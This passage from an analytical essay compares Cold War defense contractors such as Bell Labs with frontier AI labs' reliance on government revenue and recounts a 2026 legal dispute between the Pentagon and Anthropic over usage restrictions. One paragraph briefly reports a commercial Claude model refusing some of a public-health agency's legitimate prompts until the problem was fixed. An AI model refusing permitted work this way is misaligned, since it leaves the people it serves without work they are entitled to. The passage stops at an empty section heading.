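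The armed services also wanted AT&T to share the technology, and by then they had begun to pay for some of Bell Labs' transistor research. In September 1951 Bell Labs held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. In 1954 Texas Instruments, rather than AT&T, made the first commercially successful transistor. Because the lawsuit and the military's wishes both gave AT&T reason to share the technology, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

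The suit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric, which the Justice Department had wanted to split into three competing firms. But it agreed to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications and had to license its semiconductor patents cheaply. Furman calls the Defense Department AT&T's ally in its antitrust battles but does not explain how much the department's support affected the result.

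The government also controlled the Bell System's telephone business. The Federal Communications Commission regulated interstate rates and services, state commissions regulated local ones, and together they indirectly controlled Western Electric's prices and profits. These regulators could have hurt AT&T much more than the loss of a missile contract. But they were separate from the military agencies, which could not simply order a rate cut to punish a reluctant contractor.

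### Leaving Safeguard

Bell Labs' attempt to leave missile defense is the strongest evidence that a company with other income could refuse military work. The Labs had been in the field since 1955, and in February 1957 the Army made Western Electric and Bell Labs responsible for all of Nike-Zeus. By 1970 they were building Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles meant to protect the Minuteman nuclear missiles and the country's bomber bases from a Soviet attack, and a wider area from a smaller Chinese one.

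Early in 1970 Bell Labs and the Army exchanged letters about how the Labs would leave missile defense. The Labs would finish Phase 2 of Safeguard and then withdraw gradually. At first the government believed the Labs were leaving because the project had absorbed much of their energy for many years and was turning from advanced research into management and routine engineering, and because they disliked public criticism of their military role.

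On April 9 two senior Bell officials, Julius Molnar and Brockway McMillan, gave the White House a more troubling reason. They told Laurence Lynn, who worked for President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but would do very little for the missions the government had given it. Kissinger (1970), in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, summarized their objections for Nixon on April 15, and Lynn had sent him the details the day before:

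- **Minuteman missiles.** Six to ten Soviet SS-11 missiles could destroy the radars that the defense relied on. The officials conceded that the Soviet Union would need new warheads to do this, but expected it to have them before Safeguard was ready.
- **Attack from China.** China could send balloons along with its warheads, and the long-range radar could not tell the two apart in space. The defense would have to wait until the warheads entered the atmosphere, by which time it could protect only an area of some 200 miles around each site.
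- **Bombers.** Submarines could attack the bomber bases with missiles on low trajectories, which Safeguard would not stop.

Molnar and McMillan blamed the government for much of this. Bell had designed the parts for Sentinel, an earlier version of the system, and the government had then changed the system's missions. Because of delays, the finished system would face more advanced weapons, and officials were advertising abilities that no version had been designed to have. Bell could suggest improvements, such as three radars at each site instead of one, but they would be expensive or take a long time.

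Neither Lynn nor Kissinger believed these were the real reasons. The arguments had been public for at least a year, and technical experts had known them for much longer, so Lynn could not see why Bell would suddenly leave on grounds of "conscience." He called the company's account "highly self-serving" because it blamed everyone except Bell. He suggested that the Labs might have changed internally, that rising costs might have made the project unattractive, or that Bell might have foreseen a serious technical problem and wanted to get out in time. An unsigned comment at the end of Kissinger's memorandum offers a different guess: "their scientists & P.R. fears."

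The White House was alarmed despite the doubts about Bell's motives. Safeguard was already controversial, and Lynn thought it would "seal the fate of the program" if people learned that the company building Safeguard had no confidence in it. Kissinger told Nixon that the arguments were unimpressive in themselves but "potentially devastating" coming from Bell's senior officials. Lynn and Kissinger worried most about Bell's technical reputation, which gave the company influence over the program regardless of the program's share of Bell's sales.

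The memoranda contain no proposal to punish Bell. Kissinger promised only to find out what was going on so that the administration could deal with any problems. Threatening to withdraw contracts would have made little sense, because Bell wanted fewer of them. Lynn thought the company might want a government organization to replace Bell's management, and he expected that to be difficult. But two memoranda written a day apart are weak evidence of what the government did afterwards, and both men supported the program that Bell was criticizing.

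If the unsigned comment was right and Bell wanted to leave because its scientists disliked the work, then the employees it most needed to keep had more influence over it than its military customer did. That would fit jhallard's argument that a government can't easily control a frontier lab whose researchers are free to leave. If the technical objections were sincere, Bell was using its financial independence to give an unwelcome opinion. Both explanations could be true, since scientists who thought the system would fail had a professional reason to avoid it.

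Bell stayed on the project, and Bell Laboratories later reported that it had completed the development of Safeguard on schedule, including the first installed site, in North Dakota, and that the system had met its performance specifications. By then, changes during development had drastically reduced the number of sites. The report presents all this as a success, which does not contradict what Molnar and McMillan had told the White House. They had said in 1970 that the system would meet its specifications, but complained that a system could do so and still fail to protect what it was supposed to protect.

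For some time, Bell kept building a system that its own senior officials thought would be of little use. A company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its sales might have done the same, but it would have found it much harder to tell the White House about those doubts and plan its departure. Because Bell had other income, it was free to leave at the end of an agreed phase. It did not try to stop work in the middle of one, so the case doesn't show whether it could have.

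While Bell stayed, it had to follow the customer's instructions like any other contractor. According to Bell Laboratories, the users of Safeguard insisted on controls that were useful against aircraft but ineffective against ballistic missiles. Late in the design, a committee on nuclear weapons safety required a new way of authorizing launches. The designers had already released their earlier version for manufacture and objected to what they regarded as a rule made after the fact, but they made the change.

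The company decided to leave missile defense but continued other military work, including running Sandia for no fee. In 1974 the Justice Department brought another antitrust case, which ended with the breakup of the Bell System in 1984. Nothing in the 1970 memoranda suggests that the case was connected with Safeguard. In 1988, four years after the breakup, AT&T was still managing Sandia under the contract it had signed in 1949.

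## What government pays the frontier labs, against their revenue and investment

Frontier labs whose main business is AI get little of their income from the government. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that contracts with government agencies made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, and the awards recorded under OpenAI's name come to a few million dollars. xAI is different because it now belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which earns about a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies. All of them are far below Lockheed's 81% in 1962, and Anthropic is below even the Bell System's 4.1%.

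### The 2025 awards

In June 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and on July 14 it announced three more of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The buyer was the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the military. It wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of actions instead of only producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of travel planning, where a chatbot can suggest an itinerary and an agent could also book it.

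The department's notices covered both combat and office work. OpenAI emphasized cyber defense and office work, such as helping service members get health care and making sense of purchasing data. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies.

Each award is a "prototype other transaction agreement." Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a binding contract that lets the department pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. The federal records list the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how contractors record their costs and charge them to the government. The labs therefore seem to have received less supervision than Cold War contractors did, as well as less money.

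The $200 million is a contract ceiling. When the department signed each agreement, it obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's contract was supposed to finish in about a year, while the headline values of other big Pentagon technology deals often cover many years. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record for the agreement, shows that by March 31, 2026 the department had extended the end date to June 2027 but added only one dollar.

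HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google each show the same $1,999,998. Both records date from August 2025, so they would not include anything the department added later. The fourth award went to AIQ Phase LLC, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). This is almost certainly xAI's agreement, because it has the same terms and the next contract number, and xAI is the only one of the four labs not matched to another award. Together the four agreements had a ceiling of $800 million and initial obligations of about $8 million.

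### Other sales to the government

The labs have also won smaller awards. According to HigherGov, the military's Cyber Command gave OpenAI $3.5 million in October 2025 for a year of training on its AI platform, and obligated the full amount. Google also sells computing under the Pentagon's main cloud contract. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002 W519TC25FA214* lists a $3.7 million order from September 2025, and HigherGov's *HC105023D0002 FA872626FB006* lists a January 2026 order for up to $7.6 million over about three years. It is unclear how much of either order, if any, paid for AI models.

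Civilian agencies pay very little. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, arranged discounted deals with AI companies. GSA (2025) announced that xAI would supply its Grok models for $0.42 per agency. Google's offer, "Gemini for Government," cost $0.47. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also made agreements.

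Prices like these could be temporary. *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a page by Carahsoft, which resells Google's products to agencies, gave September 30, 2026 as the last day for the $0.47 rate. But that same month, OpenAI offered federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half off usage charges (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). If a million public employees signed up, their licenses would normally cost $180 million a year, but OpenAI would collect only the discounted usage charges.

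Some government purchases of a lab's models don't appear under the lab's name. The full announcement of the July 2025 awards, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, says that military staff could already use commercial models through platforms such as Ask Sage and the Maven Smart System. An agency that buys access this way may pay the company that runs the platform, which then pays the lab. The same can happen when an agency uses a model through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

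The labs' agreements for classified networks are the biggest gap in the count. OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). xAI made a similar deal in March. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google followed and has confirmed the contract without discussing the details. These agreements may be worth much more than the 2025 awards, but they would have to be very large to change the general result. At its latest sales, OpenAI would need about $1.6 billion a year from the government, eight times the full ceiling of its 2025 contract, to reach the Bell System's 4.1%.

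### Each lab's share

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion. If the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million that year, it would have made up 1.5% of that revenue. But the department had obligated only $2.0 million under that agreement and $3.5 million under the Cyber Command award, for a total of $5.5 million, or 0.04% of revenue.

OpenAI's sales have since grown quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives the same amount, and its margin figures come from investor documents viewed by The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would be $40 billion a year.

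Anthropic's latest figure is firmer because it comes from the company's own filing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months. For 2025, the table uses Sacra's estimate, in *Anthropic*, of a $9 billion run rate at the end of the year.

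| Company and period | Yearly sales | $200 million as a share | Recorded obligations as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 × 4 (unnamed source) | $40 billion | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of 2025 (outside estimate) | $9 billion | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $67.8 billion | 0.3% | 0.003% |
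| SpaceX's AI business, first quarter of 2026 × 4 | $3.3 billion | 6.1% | 0.06% |

The last column uses obligations of $5.5 million for OpenAI and $2.0 million each for Anthropic and xAI, so it covers only the awards described above and excludes sales through other companies. The column before it shows the shares if the Pentagon spends the entire ceiling within twelve months. If the Pentagon spread that spending evenly over the two years in the records, the shares would be half as large.

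Anthropic's 2025 percentages are probably too low, because they use a year-end run rate of $9 billion. If the company booked half of that as revenue in 2025, both percentages would double. The 2026 row is hypothetical, because the Pentagon has since cancelled Anthropic's agreement.

The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full amount customers pay for its models through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI might report $80. A government contract of a given size therefore looks slightly smaller relative to Anthropic's reported revenue.

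### What the companies disclosed

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business and its risks in a prospectus, and two prospectuses directly state the share of revenue that comes from government. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, says that government agency contracts account for less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. If the same share held for the first nine months of 2026, those contracts would have brought in less than $332 million.

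This is better evidence than the spending records because Anthropic knows what it was paid. But "government agency contracts" may not cover all government use. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic made 48% of its sales through cloud partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. If 2% of those sales were to agencies and Anthropic didn't count them as government contracts, the government share of its sales would be about one percentage point higher.

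The disclosure also casts doubt on Dubach's unsourced chart. He put the government's share of Anthropic's revenue at 2%, at least twice what the company reported, although he may have been counting a different year or including indirect sales. His 5% for OpenAI would be about $655 million of its 2025 revenue, more than three times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so it has not yet had to publish a prospectus, which could show the actual share.

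SpaceX disclosed a much higher share, with federal agencies supplying about 20% of its revenue in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. Its total revenue was $18.7 billion, according to Jacobs' *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO with rockets, AI, and Mars ambitions*, so the government paid SpaceX roughly $3.7 billion that year. The customers included NASA, the Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. SpaceX's share is almost the same as General Electric's 21% in 1962.

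### Google and xAI inside larger companies

Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. Its yearly revenue is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so even the full $200 million from the Pentagon would be at most about 0.1% of sales. The award would be a larger share of its AI revenue alone, but Alphabet, like AT&T, could easily replace the money. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offer price, over 500 times the maximum value of Google's AI award.

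xAI's position is almost the reverse. Its AI contract is small, but its parent does a great deal of other government business. SpaceX's AI business, which also includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Filing Drops* (2026). The $200 million ceiling would be 6.1% of a year's sales at that rate, and more if it were possible to leave out X's advertising and subscriptions.

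The larger exposure comes from rockets and satellites. If xAI refused a Pentagon request about Grok, officials could reconsider about $3.7 billion a year in other business with its parent company. An independent lab with the same AI contract would risk only that contract. xAI's managers could take this difference into account even if no such dispute has happened.

SpaceX gave investors a related warning in its prospectus. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that the company might put its plans for data centers in orbit ahead of new government work, and that this could affect its relationship with regulators in the same government.

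The government's share of SpaceX's revenue could fall quickly even if the company kept all its federal contracts. Anthropic, a direct competitor in AI, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing capacity through May 2029, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Adding $15 billion to SpaceX's 2025 revenue would reduce the government's share from about 20% to 11%.

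### What it would take to match the Cold War

Sacra put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion in July 2026. A lab with that run rate would need about $2.7 billion a year from the government to match the Bell System's 1962 share of 4.1%, and about $53 billion to match Lockheed's 81%. By the end of October, Sacra's estimate had risen to $80 billion, which raises the two amounts to about $3.3 billion and $65 billion.

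The lower amount, $2.7 billion, is possible. It would be about 2% of total federal spending on technology, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $140 billion a year. Although it is more than thirteen times the ceiling of a 2025 award, an agency that adopted AI throughout its work could plausibly spend a large part of it.

Paying one lab the higher amount, $53 billion, would take 38% of all federal technology spending. If OpenAI, with a run rate of about $50 billion in September, also matched Lockheed's share of revenue from government, the two labs together would take about two-thirds. The Pentagon could cover $53 billion from its total budget of roughly $1 trillion, but it would have to buy AI on the scale of a major weapons program.

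These sums apply only if the government's purchases replace private ones and the lab's total revenue stays at $65 billion. A lab that kept $65 billion in private sales and added government work on top would need about $277 billion from the government before that work made up 81% of its revenue, which is nearly twice all federal technology spending. To match the Bell System's share, it would need $2.8 billion instead of $2.7 billion. A lab could therefore become as dependent as the Bell System by selling more to agencies, but to become as dependent as Lockheed it would also have to lose most of its private customers or never have had many.

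### Investors and losses

Private investment is larger still. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, three months before it received a Pentagon award with a maximum value of 0.5% of that amount. Anthropic's stock market offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, and a group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares privately. Anthropic may not have received all of the $81.3 billion, because existing shareholders also planned to sell stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

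Some of the labs also lose money much faster than the Pentagon has been paying them. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $118 million a day. The $200 million ceiling would cover less than two days of that, and the $2.0 million that the department had obligated would cover about 24 minutes. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter, so the full ceiling would last it about a week. (An operating loss can include costs that a company doesn't pay in cash, so these comparisons are only approximate.)

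Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. Most of its reported net loss of $23.29 billion reflects an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

Anthropic's future bills are much bigger than its losses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay this from its cash, but the total equals thirteen years of current revenue, so the company has to keep growing, raise more money or renegotiate.

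A sceptic could accept all these figures and still doubt the labs' independence. A company that spends more than it earns needs investors, and a government that can frighten them can influence the company without being a large customer. OpenAI does need investors. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and spent about $20.9 billion, so money from investors, whether new or left over from earlier rounds, covered roughly half of its operating costs. Measured by size alone, OpenAI depends on investors more than IBM or the Bell System depended on defense work in 1962.

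But a lab that loses one investor can approach another, whereas Lockheed could not replace the Pentagon as a customer. To use the labs' need for capital against them, officials would have to make most of the major investors worry at the same time.

In February 2026 the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic described both events in its prospectus and warned that government attitudes could hurt its relations with customers, partners and investors. Buyers in its IPO still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range the company had set earlier in November, and the price rose further when trading began. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that the sale was larger than SpaceX's $75 billion offering in June.

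The result suggests that official hostility does not automatically cut off a lab's funding. But it came nine months after the order, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was close to the $18 billion Fortune had expected for all of 2026. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it might still have to issue, compared with the $2 trillion people were discussing in early October. These figures don't show whether the dispute lowered the price. OpenAI would be a harder test, since it needs outside money sooner and has less revenue.

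### Why a lab might want a small contract

The labs seem to want more from government work than the fees agencies pay them. xAI charged $0.42 per agency and promised that its engineers would help agencies start using Grok, though a single hour of that help probably costs more than the fee. Both xAI and OpenAI announced new "For Government" divisions along with their Pentagon awards, although the department had obligated only $2 million to each.

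Ordinary marketing could account for much of this. Software companies often give away a product to win customers who will pay later, and OpenAI's 2026 agreement still charges for usage. A lab might also want government users because banks and hospitals have more reason to trust a model that a military or intelligence agency trusts with sensitive work. A lab that hopes for help with regulation or electricity may also want to be on good terms with officials. AT&T ran Sandia for no fee while it faced an antitrust suit, and its motives were equally hard to separate.

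When a lab charges the government a low price, officials have little money they can threaten to withhold. But they can still threaten to end the relationship if the lab values it for other reasons.

Anthropic's most serious risk was losing other customers. When the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract, Fortune judged the loss minor and thought the larger concern was how many businesses would have to stop using Anthropic's models. Amazon and Google, which both hold Pentagon cloud contracts, handled nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 2026. The prospectus also lists two unnamed customers that each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, while all of its contracts with government agencies accounted for less than 1%. As a rough comparison, if one of those two customers had left to keep its own business with the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost more than twelve times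 as much revenue as it earned directly from the government.

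## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of the claim that a company with little government income can refuse what the government asks. The company, which gets less than 1% of its revenue from government agencies, rejected a Pentagon demand in February 2026 and had still not accepted it in late November. It survived and kept growing. But the government did much more than stop buying from Anthropic. A judge suspended the government's most sweeping measures within a month, so nobody knows how the company would have fared if they had lasted.

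### The demand and the refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, relying mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

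In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

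On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

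Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

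Several agencies acted at once. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service, the government's personnel office blocked access, and the State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. It was the first American company to receive such a designation publicly, according to CTV News. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had called Anthropic a hostile party, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

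### How the designation works

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010. It covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The secretary may exclude a supplier from these systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that nothing less intrusive would work. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

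The newer law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines risk more broadly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the definition includes the chance that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Suppliers normally get notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth found an urgent national security interest and acted without giving Anthropic either.

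Neither designation bars Anthropic from the whole federal government or applies to a contractor's unrelated business. Under the 2018 law, a company that builds radar for the Navy and also sells weather forecasts to farmers must keep Claude out of its radar contract, but it can still use Claude for the forecasts. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that this was the plain meaning of the letter he had received.

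Hegseth's announcement went much further, because it would have made the radar company give up Claude altogether. Read literally, it would also have stopped Amazon and Google, as Pentagon contractors, from selling Claude to anyone, threatening nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no statutory authority for such a ban, and the government's lawyers later conceded this in court.

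| Measure | What it covered | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's boycott, February 27 | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law, March 3 | Supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin ruled it unlawful |
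| Designation under the 2018 law, March 3 | Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it | In force after an appeals court upheld it |

The legal limits may not fully protect Anthropic's other sales to contractors. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors must certify that they don't use Claude in military work. Some may find it easier to stop using Claude everywhere than to prove they have kept it out of one part of the company. Lin also observed that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly enforce the boycott by giving future work to companies that avoided Anthropic.

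### The rulings

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in Washington, D.C. On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction in the California case, a temporary order that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

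On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the department obtained AI during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly.

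Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went mostly in Anthropic's favor. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covered covert sabotage and did not apply to a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms.

There was little evidence of danger. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. But Claude does not change once it is on the department's systems, and Anthropic cannot access it there. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install it. Anthropic did lose one claim, because it failed to show that Trump had exceeded his constitutional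 powers.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions." But it held that motive did not matter under the 2018 law and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

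The courts also emphasized different facts. Lin treated the two prohibitions as contract terms, while the majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. Both can be accurate, since a model may refuse a request that the contract allows. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude did this at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, refusing some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The incident makes the Pentagon's concern about reliability easier to understand, but it involved a version built for the general public, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

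Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role also had to stop using Claude.

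Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to almost any government contractor. This objection is serious for AI companies because the leading labs all train their models to refuse some requests. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on November 18 the government opposed a rehearing and said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he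 wrote on November 20.

The two sides had announced no settlement by then either. Michael told CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, neither of which is among the two prohibitions in Lin's account. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," which does not rule out other uses. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) had reported in September that the department was close to moving its classified work to other models.

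Other officials wanted to work with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed collaborating on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were starting to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model a few weeks after Hegseth called the company a risk.

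### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic's direct sales to the government were the smallest part of the money at risk. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers with ties to the department. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." The ruling gives no separate figure for sales to federal agencies.

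Fortune had expected Anthropic to take in $18 billion in 2026. Direct government contracts made up less than 1% of revenue, so they would have brought in under $180 million. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Anthropic expected to lose roughly 11% or more of the year's revenue, over eleven times the revenue from those contracts. Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it gave the estimate, so the figure may be high, but the government offered no evidence against it.

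Before the injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms warned clients that the measures might apply broadly and suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with the company. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to the Pentagon. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

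Anthropic now says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Al Jazeera and Reuters. No court has checked that amount. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, but the government argued to Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin said that was because of her injunction.

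Over the same months, Anthropic reported that its revenue run rate rose from $14 billion in February to over $30 billion in April and over $47 billion in May. The government cited reports of this growth to argue that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures before her since March 26, so sales after that date could not show what the measures would have done.

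Revenue growth doesn't measure the sales a company failed to make. If Anthropic's run rate would have reached $50 billion in May without the dispute, then the dispute cost it $3 billion a year, even though its run rate more than tripled. The totals also combine defense contractors with other customers, so Anthropic could have lost nearly all of its defense-related sales and still reported record growth.

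The growth is better evidence about the effect of the designation under the 2018 law, which no court suspended, than about the far broader ban on doing business with any military contractor. Anthropic was already shut out of contractors' Pentagon work when it grew from $30 billion to $47 billion and raised a record amount in its stock market offering. A lab with large and fast-growing civilian sales can apparently withstand that exclusion. The broader ban lasted only 27 days before Lin suspended it, too short a time for many customers to replace a product they had built into their own software.

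### What the other labs agreed to

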